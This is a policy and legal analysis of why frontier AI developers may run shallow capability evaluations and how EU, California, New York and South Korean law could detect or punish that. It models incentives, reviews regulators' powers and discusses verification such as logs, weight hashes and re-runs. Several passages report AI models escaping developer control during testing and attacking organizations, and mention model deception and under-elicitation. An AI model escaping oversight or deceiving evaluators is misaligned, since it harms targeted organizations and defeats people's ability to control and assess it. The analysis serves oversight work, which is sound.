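*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that a developer's conflict of interest shapes its testing. Developers plan their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch instead of looking for as many failures as possible, and competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. The paper concludes that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", but its evidence does not support a claim that strong. For example, it reports that fewer than half of organizations monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse. This figure covers organizations in general, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that build the most capable models.

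Developers have their own reasons to find out what their models can do. Customers pay for ability, so research showing that a model is good at hacking is also product research. Employees use new models before anyone else does, so the developer could be among the first to suffer an accident. After a release, a hazard that the testers missed can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with governments. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and commits to watch for better techniques and reassess. A company interested only in mild results would have little reason to make that commitment, although it is easy to make and hard to check.

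However, a developer may want to know what its model can do without wanting to put the finding in an official report. Its engineers may learn a great deal about the model's hacking ability while improving its coding, yet the formal evaluation, which triggers the safeguards and the delay, can still be modest. If somebody later finds the engineers' messages, the company will look worse than if it had never known, so it has a reason to keep the two kinds of work apart.

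Aviram gives an example of how outside pressure can lead a company to choose an effective compliance program over a sham. Acme Corporation gains $5 from misconduct. An effective program costs $3 and stops the misconduct, while a sham costs $1 and stops nothing. The legal penalty is $10, or $5 for a company with a program, and the court cannot tell the two programs apart. Without outside pressure, the sham leaves Acme $1 worse off (5 − 1 − 5) and the effective program leaves it $3 worse off, so Acme chooses the sham. But suppose some customers and employees can tell the difference, and their boycott costs Acme $3 if it runs the sham. The sham then leaves Acme $4 worse off, and the effective program becomes cheaper.

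The real case Aviram had in mind was Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm, which lost many of its clients before any court had punished it. They left after Enron's bankruptcy had shown that something was wrong. A developer loses customers over a careless AI evaluation only if the hazard causes damage that people trace to the model, or if outsiders expose the carelessness some other way.

### When a shallow test pays

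Both the penalty and the developer's own losses fit into one inequality. Suppose a thorough test costs the developer c more than a shallow one. The model has a hazard with probability p. If it does, the thorough test finds the hazard with probability s₁ and the shallow test with probability s₀. Finding it costs the developer D in delay and extra safeguards. If the test misses the hazard and the model ships, the developer expects to lose L. An enforcer proves that a shallow test was shallow with probability q, and the fine is F.

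Choosing the thorough test raises the chance of a positive finding by p(s₁ − s₀), and lowers the chance of shipping a missed hazard by the same amount. The shallow test therefore saves the developer c in testing and p(s₁ − s₀)D in expected delay and safeguards. In return the developer faces an average of qF in fines and an extra p(s₁ − s₀)L in expected losses. A shallow test pays when

c + p(s₁ − s₀)D > qF + p(s₁ − s₀)L

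In this illustration, a thorough test costs $2 million more than a shallow one, the chance of a hazard is 20%, and a positive finding costs $100 million. The sensitivities are 0.9 for the thorough test and 0.2 for the shallow one, as in the invented case. Then p(s₁ − s₀) is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the gain from a shallow test is $2 million + 0.14 × $100 million = $16 million.

If a missed hazard costs the developer nothing (L = 0), a $1 million fine cannot deter the shallow test, even if the enforcer wins every case, because the shallow test saves $16 million. A $600 million fine deters it once q, the chance of being fined, exceeds about 2.7% (16 ÷ 600). If a missed hazard would cost the developer $150 million, the expected loss from testing badly is 0.14 × $150 million = $21 million, so the thorough test is cheaper even without a fine.

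Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of what matters most:

| Assumption changed | Gain from a shallow test | q needed if F = $600m and L = 0 | L needed with no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16m | 2.7% | $114m |
| Thorough testing costs nothing extra | $14m | 2.3% | $100m |
| A positive finding costs $10m | $3.4m | 0.6% | $24m |
| A positive finding costs $1bn | $142m | 24% | $1,014m |
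| The chance of a hazard is 2% | $3.4m | 0.6% | $243m |

On these figures, only $2 million of the $16 million comes from saving on specialists, and the rest comes from avoiding a positive finding. A government that paid the entire extra cost of thorough testing would therefore barely change the developer's choice. A ban on releasing dangerous models raises the cost of a positive finding, which makes shallow testing more tempting, as in Coglianese and Lazer's planning example. A developer that already has strong safeguards ready loses less from a positive finding, so it has less reason to avoid one.

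The last row of the table covers a developer that thinks its model is probably harmless. Such a developer gains little from a shallow test but also risks little by running one, so the cost of thoroughness matters more. With L at $150 million, thoroughness pays only if the developer puts the chance of a hazard above about 5.7%. Self-interest is therefore a weak protection when the developer is confident, and a developer that has never tested seriously may be confident without good reason.

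The loss L covers only what the developer expects to bear. Suppose a missed hazard would do $5 billion of damage to the public, and the developer expects to bear 1% of it, or $50 million. Thorough testing would prevent an expected $700 million of damage (0.14 × $5 billion) and cost the developer $16 million. The developer would still test shallowly, because its own share of the prevented damage is only $7 million. A fine has to make up the $9 million difference, which a $600 million fine does once q passes 1.5%.

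These thresholds for q look low, so the enforcer doesn't need to catch most shallow tests. This is the main reason to doubt the absolute form of the pessimistic argument. But q is the chance that anybody examines the evaluation multiplied by the chance that the enforcer can then prove its case. If a regulator examines one evaluation in ten and can prove its case for one in four of the shallow ones it examines, q is 2.5%, slightly too low for the basic case. For the team that worked for ten days and stopped early, the chance of proof may be close to zero, in which case no fine is large enough.

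Mistaken fines weaken the deterrent further, because the inequality assumes that an enforcer never punishes a thorough team. If courts fine 5% of shallow testers and 3% of thorough ones, testing thoroughly reduces the risk of a fine by only two percentage points. With a $600 million fine, that reduction is worth $12 million, which is less than the $16 million gain from testing shallowly, so shallow testing is still more profitable. Such mistakes are likely when honest experts disagree about how much effort is enough, and a larger fine also does more harm to careful developers who are wrongly punished.

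Raising F can also lower q. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies a game in which an auditor decides how often to check an AI system's work, and shows that a larger penalty for the system leads to fewer audits. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Because checking is costly, the auditor checks only if there is enough cheating to find. In equilibrium it checks just often enough to leave the other side indifferent between cheating and behaving. Doubling the fine therefore halves the rate of checking, and the amount of cheating depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. In laboratory experiments, higher punishments reduce inspection, but people also respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. A regulator can avoid the paradox if a law or a fixed budget commits it to a certain rate of inspection whatever it expects to find.

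### Writing a detailed standard

If the law listed what a good evaluation consists of, an enforcer could prove a breach by comparing the logs with the list, but compliant work can be empty for two reasons. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012), a study of organizations, distinguishes them. In a policy–practice gap, an organization announces a policy and does not carry it out. In a means–ends gap, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell thought researchers had concentrated on the policy–practice gap while the means–ends gap had become more common and did more damage.

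A trustworthy log would expose a policy–practice gap, such as a developer reporting 12 tries per task when it ran one, but not a means–ends gap, such as a developer running all 12 tries on tasks that test nothing an attacker needs.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that getting participants to comply with a standard (closing the policy–practice gap) can make the standard less likely to achieve its goals (widening the means–ends gap). The paper's examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels for fair-trade coffee and responsibly caught fish. Wijen calls a field opaque if outsiders have trouble seeing what people in it do, working out which practices cause which results, and measuring those results. Vague rules in such a field make it easy for participants to pretend to comply, so the people who run a standard respond with specific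 and uniform rules, strong incentives, and training in best practice. But because causes are complex and the right practice differs from place to place, uniform rules will often be wrong, and they stop well-meaning participants from doing something better.

Fairtrade, for example, bans child labor, a rule that is easy to state and fairly easy to check. Critics whom Wijen quotes reported that, for some poor farming families, enforcing the ban could reduce the income that paid for the children's schooling. They also reported that requiring small farmers to join cooperatives had strengthened the local cocoa bosses who were exploiting them. In both cases farmers could fully obey the rule and end up further from its purpose. Wijen does not expect this in transparent fields such as athletics, where the rules are few and clear and strict drug tests do not get in the way of fair play.

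AI evaluation fits Wijen's description of an opaque field. For example, a regulator that saw two models' scores level off at about 2.5 million tokens could reasonably have written that budget into a standard. But far larger budgets still raised scores on AISI's hacking puzzles, so a developer that followed the standard there would have gotten a misleadingly low score while fully complying.

Wijen's argument is theoretical and offers no new measurements, and the evidence it cites on whether sustainability standards help is mixed. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) disputed it in the same journal in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, and Wijen replied in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra* (2015). Wijen suggests improving rules, not abandoning them, by thinking through their side effects before adopting them, selecting and training participants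 to share the standard's goals, and combining a few universal principles with separate rules for different settings. Separate rules for hacking and biology tests would be easy enough to write, but getting a developer to share the goal is harder because a positive finding would still cost it $100 million.

Whether a detailed standard helps depends partly on how developers would behave without it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a test meeting every item on a list has a sensitivity of 0.5, and that developers stop there because nobody can punish them for not doing more. Careless developers, whose tests would have had a sensitivity of 0.2, improve to 0.5. Thorough developers, who would have reached 0.9, fall to 0.5 if they come to treat the list as all they need to do. In that case, average sensitivity rises from about 0.38 to 0.5 if a quarter of developers would have been thorough, but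 falls from 0.55 to 0.5 if half would have been. The standard raises the average only if fewer than about 43% of developers would have been thorough without it.

There is good reason to expect some slipping back. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks well. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills tested. Similarly, workers paid by the piece make more pieces of lower quality, and if the factory can guarantee quality, they may wear out the machines instead.

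In their model the agent chooses a set of efforts t, one for each task, and the employer sees noisy signals of them and pays a rate α for each signal. The employer does best by choosing the rates that maximize

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

where B is the benefit of the work and C is what the effort costs the agent. The last term is the price of making a cautious agent bear the luck in the measurements. It grows with the agent's dislike of risk (r), with the noise in the signals (Σ) and with the square of the pay rates. Paying a high rate for a badly measured task is therefore expensive, so the employer pays a low rate for it or nothing. If the employer then pays a high rate for a well-measured task, and the agent's cost depends only on total effort, the agent moves effort to where the pay is. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the incentive on any one task should get weaker as the competing tasks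 become harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentives, even though good measures of some of the work exist.

An enforcer can count tries, tokens and tasks, but it can't easily measure the hours a specialist spends working out which step of an attack the model would make easier, or searching for the prompt that makes the model succeed. If the law fines developers over the countable items, a safety team with limited staff will move people to those items and their documentation. Bromley and Powell similarly warned that the effort to monitor work whose results are hard to see takes resources away from the work.

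The fixed wage does not carry over to developers, though. It works when the agent will do a reasonable amount of every task without being paid for each one. A salaried teacher has no reason to want incurious pupils, but a developer has a reason to want the unmeasured part of its evaluation done badly, because the dangerous findings come from that part. Removing the countable requirements would leave the developer with the incentives in the inequality, and on the figures above it would go back to the afternoon test.

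Holmström and Milgrom have a more useful result here, which is that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another, so that strong incentives on the first do not draw effort away from the second. For AI, the developer would run the tests and keep the logs under strict rules, while someone with no stake in the launch would choose the test tasks and judge what the scores mean.

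A law can also combine a list with a general duty. Scott and Triantis observe that commercial contracts usually mix precise and vague terms, and that the precise ones narrow the range of evidence from which a court chooses its proxies. An evaluation law could require a minimum number of tries, a test of the model version that does not refuse requests, and complete logs, and also impose a duty to test competently that these items alone do not satisfy. The general duty would still be expensive to enforce, but the enforcer would have the logs and would only need to prove that the testers left out something any competent team would have done.

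## What current laws require, and which breaches could be proved

The EU comes closest to combining a general duty with a list. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models to an open-ended standard, and a code of practice fills in some of the detail. California and New York instead require developers to publish their own safety plans, and penalize developers that break them. In the invented case, the afternoon team would face much greater legal risk under EU law than under New York law.

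### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model. The article does not require anyone other than the provider to take part in this work.

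The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, could easily prove that a provider had no record of adversarial testing, but would have much more trouble proving that a test fell short of the state of the art. That phrase creates an obligation of means that changes as testing methods improve, so it avoids the problem of a fixed token budget becoming too small within a year. But the Commission would have to establish what the best testers were doing when the provider ran its test. Published work by government testers helps to establish this. AISI reported in March 2026 that larger token budgets raise hacking scores, so a provider could hardly claim not to know that by the autumn.

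If a provider complies with a harmonised technical standard, EU law presumes that it has met the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, but none exists yet for general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026). Until one does, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, so part of the burden of proof shifts to the provider.

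### What the code of practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary for developers. In its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, which a quick test could rarely do.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code also requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match both the abilities of likely attackers and how people will use the model. Examples include further training, better prompts, tools, and adjusting the computing budget for each attempt.

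The requirement to match attackers gives an enforcer something to measure. AISI's runs at its top token budget cost about $10 each, so a signatory that stopped far below that budget would have to argue that its attackers could not afford $10 a run. The requirement to "minimize" is less useful to an enforcer, because even the team that stopped after ten days could argue that it had complied.

A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law. Schwab and colleagues point out that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. They add that a recent package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid, so the code binds only those who sign it. To fine a signatory for a poor evaluation, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55. But the signatory's code commitments would be good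 evidence of what competent testers do, and the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine.

The code goes further than the Act on who does the testing. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply with the code, or they can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

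Both exemptions are open to dispute. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a developer that elicits little of its new model's capability may find that it scores much like an older one. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was still asking experts in June 2026 what independence and qualifications external evaluators should have. An enforcer can prove that a signatory appointed nobody, but would find it harder to prove that a suitable evaluator was available.

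### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the documentation a provider drew up under Article 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the invented case, it could ask for details missing from the one-paragraph report: how many times the engineer ran each task, on what token budget, with which version of the model, and whether anybody read the transcripts of the failed runs.

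The provider is responsible if its answers to the Commission are incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and the maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for a bad evaluation. Asking questions may be the Commission's most useful power over quality. A company that made only one try could still claim "appropriate efforts" in its report. But if the Commission asks how many tries it made, the company has to either admit to one, which is evidence of shallow work, or give a false number that the Commission can disprove with the company's logs and computing bills.

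Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of the model. It may do so when the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

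Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access for an evaluation can include the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

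These powers would let the Commission's experts use the elicitation methods that separate careful tests from careless ones. Employee-level access should include the helpful-only version, if employees have one, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Access to the weights lets the experts train the model further. If logging is off, the provider can't see the evaluators' prompts and prepare its next model for them. On paper, the experts could do everything the six-week team did.

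The regulation also requires the Commission to assess experts' independence, considering shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert had with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission does not have to reject an expert with such a contract, which is probably sensible because many people who are good at testing these models have worked with the companies that build them. Providers can object to an expert in writing.

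Suppose the Commission's experts retest the invented developer's model and raise its score from 5% to 30%. They have shown what the model can do, but to impose a fine the Commission must also find that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The developer could reply that the experts used methods nobody had when it ran its own test. The case would be much stronger if the experts had used only methods that were already public when the developer ran its test.

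The Commission has fewer options for getting a bad evaluation fixed. Article 93 lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but does not mention Article 55. The Commission can also require safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It therefore seems unable to directly order a provider to redo a poor evaluation, and would have to test the model itself or seek a fine.

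Under Article 101, the largest fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The $600 million fine in the earlier inequality is realistic for a large company, since it is 3% of a $20 billion turnover. A provider with turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million. That is roughly what the developer saved by running a shallow test in that example, so the fine would deter such a provider only if punishment were nearly certain.

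The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, and the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, but it generally has no more than ten years in total. That leaves time to use evidence that emerges after a release. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

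An interim order may worry developers more, because it would impose the delay that a developer hopes to avoid by testing shallowly. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one.

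### How the EU has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29. Mondaq describes one set of requests about the safety and security of models, including independent external evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The companies' answers are not public.

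The summer's accidents were a harder case. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had gone online during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had since sent more questions, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

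Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has used its Article 91 power to request information, but there is no public sign that it has compelled access to a model under Article 92 or fined anyone for a poor evaluation.

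The accidents also exposed a dispute about whether the Act covers the testing phase, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules therefore do not cover testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports their argument and the reply of a Commission spokesman, who said that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

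This matters because developers run most evaluations before release. If a company later sells the model, the duty clearly applies. If it keeps the model for its own use, the four members' reading would mean that even a very careless evaluation broke no rule. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the accidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but no court has ruled on this.

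The New Indian Express reports that US export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but it can't override US export controls.

The AI Office has about 125 staff by that newspaper's count. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a total of 140, with 40 working on AI safety. The careful test in the invented case took 24 weeks of specialists' work. Forty people working 45 weeks a year could repeat 75 such tests annually, but only if all of them were skilled testers with no other duties, and each new model needs tests for several kinds of harm. The AI Office can probably question every major developer closely, but it can't thoroughly retest every model. Its choice of which models to retest will affect the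 chance of proof, q, in the earlier inequality.

Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, raised the same concern in an open letter that Uuk summarizes. They told EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results and how much computing power a company uses.

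### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, are now very similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and in March 2026 signed the amended version, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

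Those large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their safeguards, and use third parties in those assessments. In New York, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

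Before deploying a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and how much third parties took part in them. It can redact the report to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must justify the redactions. The developer does the assessing and is held to the standard it wrote in its own framework, since neither duty includes one like the EU's "state of the art".

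Wiley lists four main violations in New York: failing to file a required document, making a false or misleading statement about the framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The last is the closest the Act comes to regulating evaluation quality. The Attorney General would have a strong case if the hypothetical developer's framework promised 12 tries per task and its logs showed only one. If the framework promised only "appropriate elicitation", the developer has probably complied.

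The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises. American meat inspectors faced the same limit with the plans that meat plants wrote for themselves. Unlike those plans, the AI frameworks are public, so researchers and journalists can criticize a vague one. New York's new oversight office can also make rules requiring further reporting or publication, which could make developers disclose their elicitation methods.

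The amendment seems to have removed the annual independent audit in the December 2025 text. Wiley's list of duties in the final Act does not include one, although the firm does not say it was removed. Developers must still explain how they use third parties, but a developer could comply by describing a small role for them, without letting an auditor check its work as a whole.

Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports could alert an enforcer to a hazard that an evaluation missed. But in New York a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Every three months, New York developers must also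 send the oversight office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. This requirement addresses part of what is in dispute in the EU.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, has a maximum of $1 million per violation. Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and New York's Act gives private citizens no right to sue under it. By the earlier inequality, fines of this size are too small to deter a developer from running a shallow test, even if the fines are certain. They may still work for duties that cost little to meet, such as filing a report on time. A company could also lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety framework.

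Wiley does not describe any power in New York like the Commission's right to demand a model and test it. The Attorney General could seek transcripts and logs through the ordinary exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

### South Korea and the US Congress

Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found a binding evaluation duty on model developers only in South Korea, citing Article 30 of its 2025 framework act on AI. In their abstract, however, they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.

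The wording of Article 30, which covers verifying and certifying AI safety, may explain the inconsistency. The version South Korea's parliament passed only requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to make an effort to obtain certification beforehand, so an enforcer would have to prove that a company had not tried. The Act's largest fine, 30 million won (around $20,000), is also too small to influence any developer of advanced models.

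The same law separately requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. Schwab and colleagues note that it does not name any catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons. The areas it names include critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. A Korean regulator that wanted to punish a company for never testing its model's knowledge of weapons would have to argue that a more general category covers that risk.

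The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are still proposals in the US Congress, so no one yet has a duty to enforce them.

### Tests without pass marks

The laws described so far are unusual in binding developers at all. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, so their sample excludes the US and China. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They recorded the text of each provision, who it binds and whether it has legal force, and noted where they had searched and found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

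A survey of twenty jurisdictions found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread across sixteen of the jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Only six are in binding law, and four of those require an evaluation. Two of the four, the EU's Article 55 and South Korea's Article 30, apply to the company that built the model. The other two cover the European Commission's own assessments of certain systems built on general-purpose models, and audits of AI used in Brazilian courts.

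Schwab and colleagues made one record per section of each document, so a long guideline adds more to the total than a short statute. Many of the 90 self-assessment provisions apply to companies that use AI, not to those that build it. Rules without legal force can still have an effect. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

The provisions name sixteen methods, including safety testing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and audits. Safety testing is the most common, in 21 provisions. The great majority of provisions name a method without specifying the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. Most of the worry about weapons is about how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Human uplift testing measures this, but only two provisions in the sample include it.

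In the invented case, the developer decided that solving 10 of the 40 tasks would be a worrying result. Under a law that requires only "safety testing", it could have set the threshold at 20, chosen easier or harder tasks, or waited to see the score before deciding. An enforcer could prove that the company ran no test, but not that the model failed one, because the law does not define failure.

Legislators have decent reasons for leaving this open. Tasks become outdated quickly, as AISI's narrow hacking set did, and a pass mark written into law would run into the problem Wijen described with uniform rules. New York and California offer a partial solution by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds in advance. The developer still chooses the pass mark, but changing it after seeing the score becomes harder, at least without publishing a revised framework.

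Even a clear failure would have no legal consequences in most of these jurisdictions. Eleven of them have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The UK's AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't compel changes to them. Schwab and colleagues also found that fewer than a quarter of the rules on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

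### Which breaches could be proved

The table applies the EU, California and New York rules to things the hypothetical developer might do. The judgments assume that the developer has signed the EU code, is large enough for the US state laws to apply, and keeps truthful logs that the enforcer can obtain. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

| What the developer does | EU | California and New York |
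|---|---|---|
| Runs no evaluation | Provable: it has no records to produce | Provable if the framework promised one, or if the published report has no risk assessment |
| States 12 tries per task when it ran one | Provable from the logs, if it stated this in reply to a request | Provable as a broken promise if the framework set the number; possibly also as a false statement |
| Refuses the regulator access to the model | Provable, with a fine of up to 3% of turnover | No breach: Wiley lists no duty to give access |
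| Appoints no external evaluator | Easy to show, but "nobody qualified was available" is hard to disprove | No breach, unless the framework promised one |
| Tests only the version that refuses harmful requests | Probably provable, since careful testers already avoid this | Provable only if the framework ruled it out |
| Runs each task once on default settings, in an afternoon | Probably provable, with expert evidence about normal practice | Provable only if the framework set a higher standard |
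| Works for ten days and stops while the score is still rising slowly | Doubtful: honest experts would disagree | Very unlikely |
| Chooses tasks that an attacker would never need to solve | Doubtful: the enforcer must first prove what attackers need | Very unlikely |
| Judges a borderline result to be just below its threshold | Doubtful, unless internal messages show that staff believed otherwise | Doubtful if the threshold is a written description, provable if it is a number |

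## Which parts of a developer's evaluation an outsider can check

An enforcer judging an evaluation has three things to check: authenticity (whether the test ran as reported), effort (whether the testers made a serious attempt), and inference (whether the result supports the conclusion). In the invented case, the enforcer would check whether the model solved two of the 40 tasks, whether anybody tried hard to make it solve more, and whether a score of 5% shows that the model gives attackers no serious help.

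An outsider can read the developer's report, obtain the records behind it, rerun the test, or ask experts to judge the work. Reading the report takes the least effort but establishes the least about the evaluation's quality.

| | From the report | From the records | By re-running the test | Only by expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authenticity** | Almost nothing: a false score looks like a true one | Which model version ran, how many tries it had and what it scored, if the logs are complete and genuine | Whether the score comes out about the same | Little, apart from signs of tampering |
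| **Effort** | Which methods the developer says it used | Tries, tokens, tools, further training and staff hours | Whether more tries or better prompts raise the score | Whether the testers missed a promising approach, and when it was reasonable to stop |
| **Inference** | Whether the conclusion fits the reported score and threshold | Whether the threshold changed after the score came in, and what staff thought of a close call | A success proves the ability; another failure adds a little reassurance | Whether the tasks stand for a real attack, and how much a failure means |

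Engineers have made good progress on authenticity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked at how countries could check one another's AI projects. They describe securing an evaluation as a set of fairly narrow technical problems, and making it effective as a long-term scientific task.

### Whether the test ran as reported

Scher and Thiergart, who had rival governments in mind, think that self-reported results give "very little confidence" on their own. A company has more to fear from a false statement than a government does, because a court can fine it, but an outsider still couldn't tell a made-up score of 5% from a real one from the number alone.

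Records are better evidence. The developer keeps them and could edit them, but a fake transcript would have to match the computing bills, the file dates and what the staff remember. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology and work for many kinds of claim.

An outsider can also repeat part of the test. If the developer falsified its results on 10 of the 40 tasks and the outsider re-runs eight tasks chosen at random, at least one of the falsified tasks will be among the eight about 92% of the time. A mismatch on one task proves little, though, because a model that solves a task on one try in five will usually fail on a second try. The outsider has to repeat each task enough times to compare success rates.

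It also has to know which model the report is about. Customers select a hosted model by name, and the company can change the weights, filters or standing instructions behind that name without telling anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied the code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system's configuration. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. No name reliably led to a single configuration, not even the dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. Some of the changes may have been harmless, such as an update to the serving software,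 but customers can't tell which.

A developer can commit to a model before the test by running its weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and giving the string to the regulator. Changing one number in the weights produces a different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. An inspector who later sees the weights can recompute the string to check that they are the ones the developer committed to. An auditor can commit to its test tasks in the same way, so that it can't swap in harder ones unnoticed after seeing the model.

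*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the auditor fixes the scoring rule, the developer commits to its model, and then the auditor chooses the test questions. This order is meant to stop developers from tuning a model to do well on questions they have already seen. It also stops a developer from training its model to fail particular hacking tasks.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

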